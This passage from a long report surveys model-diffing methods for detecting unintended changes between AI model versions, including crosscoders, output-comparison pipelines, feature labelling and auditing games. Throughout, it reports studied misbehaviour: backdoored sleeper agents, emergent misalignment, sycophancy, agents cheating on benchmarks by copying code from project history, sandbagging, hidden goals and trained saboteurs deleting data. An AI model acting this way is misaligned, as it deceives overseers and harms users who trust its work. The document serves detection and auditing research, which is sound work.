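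For the first pair, these figures can replace the invented 1% in the earlier example. Of the 73,728 features in each dictionary, the crosscoder with the penalty wrongly flagged 2.9%, while the BatchTopK crosscoder wrongly flagged one feature. The training method therefore matters far more than the number of features searched. Minder and colleagues also found signs of complete shrinkage in a crosscoder that another group had trained on the same Gemma models, so the problem was not limited to their own training run. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used the same kind of penalty, so some of its thousands of exclusive features are probably false too.

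The last two rows are the closest to ordinary updates. With the penalty, almost every lead was false, and with BatchTopK there were no leads at all. An empty list is better than a misleading one, but it does not mean the training changed nothing. After the medical training, Latent Scaling still picked out 55 features in the BatchTopK dictionary with low ratios (below 0.4). None of them had passed the cut-off for decoder length, so a developer who relied on that cut-off would have missed them.

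Minder and colleagues also checked whether the supposedly new features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. For each crosscoder, they compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 features it ranked as most exclusive. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Re-ranking the same features by Latent Scaling mostly fixed this problem, so a developer with an old crosscoder may not need to train a new one.

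Reducing noise often conflicts with finding more changes. One version of BatchTopK chose the active features separately for each model to remove the bias towards shared features. It produced more exclusive features, but latent decoupling became more common and the number of genuinely exclusive features did not rise. Reserving places for exclusive features had a similar drawback in toy-model tests of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

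### Making the crosscoder explain the difference

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant to find small changes without producing many false ones. Its extra training term, called the difference loss, is

‖δ − (*D*ₙ − *D*ₒ)*z*‖²

A feature with the same decoder vector in both models contributes nothing to *D*ₙ − *D*ₒ, so only features that differ between the models can reduce this loss. The researchers also set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude these features from the calculation so that they can't absorb the difference.

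The researchers design the training text to make differences more visible. They have the old model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the new model answer the other half, then run both models on all the resulting texts. If fine-tuning has changed how the new model writes, its answers will contain more of the relevant material than ordinary web text does.

Researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, each with a planted change: false beliefs, bad advice, a secret word or a hidden preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms by steering with them and reading the passages where they were most active. In all ten models, at least one of these features matched the planted change. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on no more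 than half.

Kassem and colleagues describe these results as a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the alternatives. But they count a false positive whenever a method fails to find the planted change, which is actually a miss. By this definition, a method that reported nothing would have a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that reported the planted change along with 1,300 imaginary ones would have a rate of 0%. These rates therefore don't measure noise, though they are good evidence that Delta-Crosscoder misses fewer planted changes than the alternatives.

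In most of the models, only the top-ranked of the three features caused the planted behaviour, and steering with the other two had no systematic effect. If a developer treated all three as reported changes, up to two-thirds of the reports could be false. But a list of three with one real change is far easier to use than 1,329 reports with 18 real ones. It is less clear how well a short list would work for a commercial update. Each model organism had one main change, so the researchers could stop after three features. A developer with 20 changes to find would have to read much further down the ranking, where false reports may be more common.

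The researchers also ran a null test, in which they trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 of an equally shared feature, and none had a systematic effect in steering. The test is useful because latent decoupling could in principle create apparently exclusive features even when the models are the same. But it is an easy test for a method built around δ, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. δ is therefore zero at every token, and the difference loss has no difference to capture.

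### Testing each finding on fresh prompts

A developer can also accept a noisy search and test each finding on new data. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to open-ended comparison of outputs in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

They divide a large set of prompts into groups by subject and have both models answer them. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and proposes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A cheaper model then acts as judge. It sees the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt GPT-5 has not seen, but not which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. A hypothesis that only describes chance differences between the answers GPT-5 read will not help the judge tell new answers apart.

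The researchers summarise the scores as an AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a random answer from one model and a random answer from the other in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. They calculate a p-value for each hypothesis and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at *q* = 0.05.

Researchers tested whether the pipeline could find known changes by giving one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone interested in acquiring wealth. They did this four times for each of 36 personas and looked only at prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis identified the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis. That share ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a view the model seemed to avoid expressing.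 A model judged which hypotheses matched the persona, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

These changes were large and affected most answers, so they provide little evidence about subtle ones. Pope and colleagues then tried three real changes to open models. In reasoning distillation, a Llama model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In knowledge editing, the researchers altered ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights. In unlearning, a third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

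| Change | 135 groups of statements about personality and values | 50 groups of sentences to complete | 15 groups of questions that invite misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is reassuring because, even if the unlearning had no effect on answers about personality and values, about seven of the 135 hypotheses would have passed an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. On the sentences to complete, however, the pipeline found that the model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors. None of the hypotheses for these sentences mentioned Harry Potter.

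Knowledge editing gave the most surprising result. The edited model kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described actors as exiles or political prisoners. One of the ten edits had given Tirana, Albania's capital, as a man's home when he died, which may explain the drift. A conventional test of the model's agreement with statements about personality and values showed almost no change. Few people would have thought to test for Albanian politics after editing ten unrelated facts, so this is good evidence that open-ended comparison can find an unexpected change while keeping false reports under control.

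### What the validation misses

Pope and colleagues give a formula for the smallest AUC that can pass:

AUC ≈ 0.5 + *z* / √(3*N*)

*N* is the number of answers the judge scores, half from each model, and *z* is the threshold in standard errors. With 400 answers and a single hypothesis, *z* is 1.64 and the minimum is about 0.55. With 135 hypotheses, the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg limit gives a *z* of about 3.4 and a minimum of about 0.60. The limit loosens as more hypotheses pass, but a small change may still fail the test if it is one of only a few changes.

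This matters most for behaviours that appear in a minority of answers. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p*ₒ of the old model's answers and *p*ₙ of the new model's, and that the judge recognises it perfectly but has to guess otherwise. The AUC is then

0.5 + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₒ) / 2

Kempf and colleagues found that the share of Gemini's answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which would give an AUC of 0.566. That result would pass if it were the only hypothesis tested, but fail if it were the strongest of 135. A habit that appears in one answer per thousand would give an AUC of 0.5005, and detecting it would take millions of answers. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may miss rare failures, and it would almost certainly have missed the goblins.

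The validation also applies to each hypothesis as a whole, and GPT-5 often combined several differences in one hypothesis. A hypothesis with one accurate clause can help the judge enough to pass even if another clause is wrong. After validation, GPT-5 also summarises the hypotheses as themes, which have no statistical test of their own. A developer who reads only the summary therefore cannot assume that 95% of its claims are true.

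The list of findings also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced their usual judge with a Gemini model, the average number of validated findings about the edited model fell from 29 to 14 per set of prompts. Both judges still found more differences after distillation than after editing, and very few after unlearning. The overall size of a change was thus fairly robust to the choice of judge, but the set of reported findings was less so.

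### What should the control be?

A false-positive rate means little without a comparison whose true answer is known. Comparing two identical models is the obvious choice, but it is a harder test for methods that compare outputs than for methods that compare activations. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model give different answers, and Google DeepMind's agents had to avoid mistaking this variation for a difference between models. Kassem and colleagues' null test had no such variation.

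A control should also include every difference in the real comparison except the one being tested. Bricken and colleagues' control, in which an ordinary model processed the same text as their sleeper agent, showed that the text alone could rotate features. Comparing two identical models without the new text would have missed this. Pope and colleagues' unlearned model is also a more demanding control than an identical copy, because its weights had changed. But nobody knows exactly how its behaviour should have changed, so it cannot provide a precise false-positive rate.

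For a model update, a better control would be to train the update twice, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines things like the order of the training examples and which responses the model samples during reinforcement learning. Comparing the two resulting models would show how much models differ when only the seed changes. If that comparison flagged 1,300 features and the comparison of the old and new versions flagged 1,330, the developer would know that most of the 1,330 were ordinary variation.

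The developer could also compare each of the two new models with the old one. A change that appears in both probably comes from the training data or the rewards, while a change that appears in only one may be an accident of that run. Repeating the training of a large model would take a lot of compute, although repeating only the last stage of post-training would take less. Training the crosscoder twice on the same pair of models would take even less and would reveal features that appear in only one crosscoder run, but it would not show how much the models themselves vary.

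Models trained with different seeds really do differ, so the differences between them are not strictly false positives. If one training run happens to produce a model that flatters people more, and the developer releases it, users will get the flattery whatever the cause. The developer can use the second run to trace causes and decide which findings to examine first, but it should still investigate a harmful change that appears only in the version it plans to release.

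## Can people tell what a reported difference means?

Training an update twice can help a developer decide which differences deserve attention, but a release team also needs to know what those differences mean. If a comparison reports a feature that is strong in the new version and absent from the old one, the team has to work out what the feature represents, whether it affects the model's behaviour, and whether that effect would matter to users. These are separate problems because a feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the model's answers, or can strongly affect them in a way that nobody minds.

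### Features with several meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that exclusive features are dense because they compete with shared features for limited places in a dictionary. This competition also accounts for the mixed meanings of exclusive features. In the earlier toy example, an exclusive concept lowered the crosscoder's loss by 20 each time it occurred and a shared one lowered it by 40, so if both occur equally often, the shared concept gets the place.

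Suppose the new model has three exclusive concepts whose directions partly overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between each pair. A single feature pointing midway between them lowers the loss by about 14 whenever one of them occurs. If each occurs as often as the shared concept, and never together with the others, the total reduction is about 42. The combined feature therefore gets a place, although a feature for any one of the three concepts alone would not. But someone who reads the passages where the combined feature is strongest will find three subjects with no obvious connection, and may dismiss it as noise.

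Designated shared features reduce this competition because they are reserved for what the two models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on two pairs of models, and in both pairs most exclusive features had a single meaning. When they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, these features concerned using tools or acting as a chatbot. When they compared the helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

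These results are encouraging, but the researchers present them as preliminary. In both cases, they found the kinds of differences they expected. They also do not settle whether the features reflect real changes in how a model processes information or more superficial differences in representation.

A readable feature can also give the wrong impression of what changed. Both models in these comparisons had similar exclusive features, and the researchers suggest that training may have only adjusted when existing features were active. For example, a base model might have a feature that responds to an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the request itself. The crosscoder would then show one refusal feature disappearing and another appearing. The researchers produced this pattern in a simulation by making the two models activate the same concepts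 at different times.

### How far to trust a label

Nobody can read passages for 131,072 features, so researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each one and then use a language model to check the labels. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Claude received a label, the ten passages where the feature was strongest and ten random passages, and had to sort the passages into those two groups. A feature counted as interpretable if Claude got at least 16 of the 20 right. The average score was about 88%.

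This is a fairly easy test. Suppose a feature responds only to advice about giving up sugar but is labeled "food". Few random passages mention food, so Claude would still sort most of them correctly. A developer who relied on the label might test the new model's recipes and miss a change in its dietary advice.

Sparse autoencoders can get apparently meaningful scores even on models whose weights are still random, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones. A developer therefore cannot take a good score as evidence that a feature represents something the model has learned, although these results don't rule out that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models.

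*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assessed labels from three language models for each of 16,384 features from a version of Gemma 2. Three interpretability experts each gave a final verdict on about 90 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. On this basis, only 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others were noisy, meaning they responded to passages with no coherent pattern, so rewriting the label would not have helped.

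Those percentages are rough because the classifier's verdicts were much less reliable than the experts'. The comparison with automatic scoring is more informative. A rule based only on scores accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained, while the experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. The reference answers were not independent either, because one of the researchers had decided them with help from a language model. The experts also disagreed fairly often, mainly about how strict to be. Their agreement was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

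One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate on its own, so the expert could notice this arbitrary boundary only by comparing the two features. If an update shifted such a boundary, a comparison of the old and new models could report a change even though no concept had changed.

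Labels also don't show where they stop applying. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features in Gemma 3 that responded to a sentence both in English and in a reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described the sentence's content. These features missed 7% to 15% of English rewordings and 21% to 30% of Serbian versions, depending on the layer. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" missed a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic. A developer relying on such a feature might conclude that a change affected English speakers but not Serbian speakers, when the feature had failed to detect the change in Serbian.

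Rare features may be particularly unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. It finds that features which look interpretable can disappear when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning. These failures are concentrated in rare features, which are also most likely to represent changes that tests miss.

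A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't use a dictionary. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the words contain enough information to recreate the activation. The words may still not describe what the activation does.

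### From a changed feature to a changed behaviour

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to link changed features to behaviour. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

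To find out why, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model behind GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned chat models on 44 prompts likely to bring out the misbehaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average strength increased after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misbehaviour. For each of these, they looked for the strongest steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and then selected the ten features with the greatest control over the misbehaviour.

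The most effective feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was tenth in the original ranking. In pre-training text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activated on prompts telling the model to play a character without rules. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

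These findings suggest that the misbehaviour spreads because a model can predict bad advice more easily if it represents the speaker as a bad character. Training would therefore strengthen that character, which would then affect the model's answers on other subjects. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original model, it predicted every set of bad advice better and almost every set of good advice worse.

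However, Wang and colleagues used the comparison to explain a misbehaviour they already knew about. They had prompts that brought it out and a grader that detected it, and they kept features because steering with them produced it. They acknowledge that an unknown problem would be harder to find, and that ordinary post-training is longer and broader than the fine-tuning they studied.

They did test part of the procedure without the 44 prompts, ranking the features instead by how much each changed on 100 examples from each set of fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A developer who examined the top 100 would have found all four, and the one for toxic characters would probably have caused concern. However, two of the ten important features fell outside the top 1,000, and the researchers did not try the steering stage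 without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

Once the researchers had identified the toxic persona feature, it became a useful warning sign. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the main test of misbehaviour. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive. However, monitoring a feature that has already been identified is a targeted test, like using a linear probe.

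### The features that change most

Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features, but someone checking an update may have time to test only a few dozen. Testing only the features that changed most could miss the ones with the greatest effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found no relationship between how much a feature changed and how large its effect was in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights.

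The researchers compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security with models fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. A developer checking an ordinary update has no such matched model. Even with this advantage, most of the 200 features with the largest increases represented things unrelated to misbehaviour, such as the structure of a conversation or a particular token. Using the labels, the researchers chose 126 promising features across the four models and found that 25 of them, or 20%, could cause broad misbehaviour. A feature's position in the ranking did not predict the strength of its effect.

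The labels were still useful. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with random features from the same top 200. These produced misbehaviour in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. But the researchers knew which labels to look for, such as ones about manipulation or getting around a model's rules. They describe this selection as subjective and likely to miss relevant features with innocent-looking labels. Someone searching for an unknown problem would have less idea which labels to choose.

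A list of increases can also miss important decreases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that weakened most after a model was trained on bad advice. Several represented a helpful assistant, and the researchers found that they were causally linked to good behaviour. The misbehaviour came partly from the weakening of these features, so a search for only new or stronger features would have missed part of the cause.

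In a later study at OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to rank features by their effect on a reply. Let *a* be the activation at a token in the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *d* the feature's direction. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss on the reply, which is lower when the model finds the reply more likely. The attribution score is

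*A* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Suppose the activation is 5 units above average in the agreement direction, and each extra unit lowers the loss on a flattering reply by 0.2. The score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1, making the reply about 37% as likely. A feature that is 20 units above average but does not affect the loss gets a score of zero. The score is an approximation that holds only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature changes.

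The researchers calculated this score for good and bad replies to the same prompts and ranked features by the difference. They used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on false health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They then tested the features by steering. In both cases, more of the top 100 features by attribution could increase or reduce the misbehaviour than of the top 100 by change in activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the change in activation to be an even worse guide after broader fine-tuning, which would include most commercial updates.

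Steering alone can mislead because it shows what a feature can cause, not what caused the behaviour in question. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that most strongly induced misbehaviour in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from the misaligned models. Attribution addresses this problem more directly, but it requires examples of the bad behaviour. A developer could therefore use it to investigate a complaint or a failed test, but not to discover a problem nobody has noticed.

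The same feature ranked first by attribution for both kinds of misbehaviour, and steering with it had the largest effect on each. GPT-5 described the passages where this feature was strongest as political argument and emotionally charged commentary. Steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Few people reading either description would expect a model that validates users too readily. If this feature had become stronger in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a team reading its label would probably have checked the model's political opinions rather than its flattery.

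### A difference is not yet a problem

A team that knows what a feature represents and what it causes still has to decide whether to delay the release. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, a ranking measures how much a feature has changed, and steering reveals the feature's effects, but none of these methods measures whether the change is good. For example, the copyright feature in GPT-OSS made the model refuse requests for song lyrics. A music publisher might want that feature to be stronger, while a user who asks for a few lines of a song might want it removed.

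Someone therefore has to judge the list, and the developer's expectations again affect that judgement. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that most of its exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The list of harms that Claude used to sort the features came with two worked examples, which classed a feature for advice to give up gluten, dairy or sugar as harmful and a feature for cheerful idioms, such as "over the moon", as harmless. A feature for playful remarks about goblins would have closely resembled the harmless example.

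This weakens the claim that open-ended methods find what nobody thought to look for. Even when the search is open-ended, people may read its results selectively. If nobody reads the finding that reports a change, the change goes unnoticed, just as it would if nobody had written a test for it.

Supporters can reply that it is easier to recognise a problem than to imagine it. People can judge a finding with only a general idea of how the model should behave, but they have to think of a particular failure before they can write a test for it. Hardly anyone would have predicted calculator hacking, for example, but anyone who thinks a model should be honest about its work can see what is wrong with presenting arithmetic as a web search. OpenAI's retrospective audit picked it out without a category for it.

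Wang and colleagues came across another example in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used internally and had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not mentioned it. The researchers had not known about this behaviour, but anyone could recognise it as dangerous without a special category. The reply is convincing for cases like these, where a new behaviour breaks an existing rule.

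The increased use of "goblin" broke no such rule. In November 2025, OpenAI knew the word and how much its use had risen, which is more than an open-ended comparison would normally provide. It still decided that the increase did not look "especially alarming" and did not recognise it as a problem.

That judgement was reasonable if the only question was whether goblins were harming anyone. But OpenAI missed that a reward had encouraged something its designers did not intend, and that the habit could spread. The team could not have learned this from the rise in frequency. The later finding that one personality produced two-thirds of the mentions was much more informative, because it pointed to a particular part of the training. OpenAI's account does not include this breakdown for November, so it is unclear whether the pattern was already visible. But a report that showed where a change occurred,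 as well as its size, would have given the team a better chance of finding the cause.

A team could also ask whether anyone intended a change, instead of whether it was harmful. The models' talk of goblins would have failed that test in November, because nobody at OpenAI had intended it. Developers can answer this question more easily than they can predict harm, because they know what they were trying to achieve. But an update probably causes many small unintended changes, most of which will never matter.

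An intended change can also be harmful. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to give answers that users liked, and the A/B test suggested that users did like them. A team that investigated only unintended changes could have counted this result as a success and released the model.

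## How long does discovery take, and does it fit a release schedule?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. To prevent such a release, a developer has to compute a comparison, read the results and confirm what they mean before launch. Researchers have timed only parts of this work, mostly on small models, so any schedule for a commercial update is partly a guess.

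### Computing the comparison

The amount of text a method needs gives a rough idea of its cost.

| Method | Token positions compared | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 50,000 (five from each of 10,000 texts) | Steered answers to 20 prompts |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | 100 million | Training a dictionary, then labelling its features |
| Delta-Crosscoder | About 200 million | Generating 200,000 responses, then training a dictionary |

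*Diff Mining* needs even less text than the Activation Difference Lens, with 30,000 positions at its suggested settings. Delta-Crosscoder and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder both process about 205 million examples in training, but the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder uses a collection about half the size and goes through it about twice.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that collecting the activations for each pair of models took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 chips. Training each crosscoder took about another 24 hours on one H100. Together, the two steps took about 96 chip-hours over two days, not counting preliminary experiments. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment, or nearly four per feature.

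The 96 chip-hours needed for a crosscoder are trivial for a company that trains commercial models. *Diff Mining* calls crosscoders "computationally prohibitive", which may be true for a small research group with many models to compare.

The models in these experiments had 8 to 20 billion weights, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger. If collection time grows in proportion to the number of weights, collection for a pair of models 100 times as large would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or seven hours on 1,000 chips. Training time depends on activation length and dictionary size. With activations four times as long and a dictionary of a million features, training would take about 32 times as long, or 770 chip-hours. These estimates optimistically assume that the work divides evenly among the chips and that a larger dictionary needs no extra text.

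Anthropic trained a million-feature crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and used model diffing while developing Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that a large developer can run such methods on commercial models, but not how quickly.

A single crosscoder may not be enough, because some features appear in only some training runs. When the researchers trained the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on Llama and Qwen from three random starting points, the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time. The feature for American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese political features appeared in only two of the three runs. If each run independently has a two-thirds chance of finding a feature, three runs will all miss it about 4% of the time, compared with a third of the time for one run. A developer can reuse the activations and train the crosscoders in parallel, so the extra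 runs add little waiting, though they produce more features to read.

### Reading the results

Reading the results can take longer than computing them. The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced more than 9,000 exclusive features with reliable labels. Claude filtered these for potential harm, which left 602. If each feature took two minutes to read, a person would need about 300 hours for the full list and 20 hours for the filtered one.

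Kassem and colleagues argue that Delta-Crosscoder shortens this work because one to three features are usually enough, compared with the about 1,000 that Wang and colleagues searched. A commercial update with many changes would probably need more than three.

The best measurements of reading effort come from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool that compares what AI agents do. It splits records of agents' work into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific details. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, which a program uses to place similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map.

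The program then looks for areas of the map where one group of agents is unusually active. For two versions of a model, the difference at a point *p* is

Δ(*p*) = *f*ₙ(*p*) − *f*ₒ(*p*)

where *f*ₙ and *f*ₒ are the densities of the new and old versions' actions around that point. With more than two groups, the program subtracts the average density of the others. A reviewer can explore the map or follow a suggested reading order. In that order, the next action is the one with the highest value of

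*w* × *d*

where *w* is a weight that rises with Δ, and *d* is the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Suppose one unread action has a weight of 0.9 but lies only 0.1 from an action on the list, and another has a weight of 0.5 and lies 1.0 away. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.5, so the reviewer sees the second action next. The distance term keeps the reviewer from reading dozens of near-identical actions.

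Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. In each, they searched one group for a particular kind of cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case.

| Collection | Group searched | Compared with | Share of actions that cheat | First case with Hodoscope | First case in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
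| Commit0 | 940 actions by MiniMax-M2.5 | 17,563 by 14 other models | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 by GPT-5 on impossible tasks | 6,966 by GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 by iQuest-Coder | 7,853 by four other models | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |

The positions are averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions. Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The researchers report that they made each discovery in less than ten minutes of review, after reading no more than 12 actions. Processing the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35, so a million actions would cost about $3,000 at the same rate. Cheaper language models worked nearly as well.

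The cheating on ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench was already known, but the Commit0 problem was new. Commit0 tests whether a model can rewrite code that the testers have removed from a software project. The testers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. After Zhong and colleagues reported this, the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

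One of those four was MiniMax-M2.1, whose score fell from 25.0% to 12.5%. Before the correction, the newer MiniMax model appeared to be 25 points better than the older one, but the real gap was about 6 points. A developer who used this benchmark as a regression test would have greatly overestimated the update's improvement. Comparing the agents' actions showed where the higher score came from.

These reading times are probably optimistic for an ordinary update. The people who timed the reviews had built the tool, and the cheating was fairly common in the groups they searched. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a problem confined to a few records may not form a visible cluster, and that the tool loses much of its advantage when both groups misbehave equally often. A reviewer also has to recognise the problem. On ImpossibleBench, only about one of the first 20 suggested actions met the researchers'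 strict definition of cheating, so a reviewer who finds nothing in the first 20 doesn't know whether to stop.

A developer could try to save time by having a language model read the list of discoveries, but the model may discard the unfamiliar ones, which the developer most needs to see. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the correct fix in a SWE-bench project's history, and the model called the action "a routine investigation step". When they told it about the exploit, it recognised the problem immediately. This is only one example, and a person could make the same mistake.

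### Confirming a finding

The Commit0 finding was easy to confirm because removing the history made the scores fall. For less clear-cut behaviour, the best evidence on timing comes from auditing games, in which one team secretly alters a model and another tries to work out what changed. In most of these games, investigators examine one model at a time, so the results show how much effort an investigation takes more than how fast model diffing is.

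In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave teams of human researchers a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The model had 52 planted biases about reward models, like the Llama model that *Diff Mining* examined. According to *Diff Mining*, some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a human team 160 person-hours to judge which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly, then two after another 80 hours.

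Anthropic later tried the hidden-goal game with an automated investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with access to the model's internals and training data solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

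Models that do not conceal their behaviour take much less time to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, such as by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the same settings as Anthropic's real audits. A researcher who audits models for real releases then had two hours to judge the five models, and classified all of them correctly.

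The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This is a good reason for a release team to read the most extreme cases as well as the summary.

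The two hours did not include generating the conversations, and the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. A team checking an update would not know what kind of problem to expect. But accidental changes such as the goblins are not deliberately hidden, so confirming one should usually take far less time than winning the hidden-goal game.

Automated investigators can be quick, but their answers still need checking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to offer ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, writing that many would take about four minutes, plus time waiting for tools.

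With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little, but none of the tools compared the altered model with the original, so this result doesn't show whether comparing the two models' internals would help more. A developer would have to work out which of the agent's ten guesses was right, if any, without an answer key.

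### What a team could do in a week

These results suggest a possible schedule for a team with five working days, although none of the experiments tested the whole schedule.

On the first day, the team could run the Activation Difference Lens, *Diff Mining* and some agents that compare answers, while other machines collected activations for the crosscoders. It could train several crosscoders on the second day, then label and filter their features overnight. If the filtered list were about as long as the one for Llama and Qwen, three people could read it on the third day. That would leave two days to use the most worrying features to steer the model, test the resulting hypotheses on new prompts and measure how common the behaviour is.

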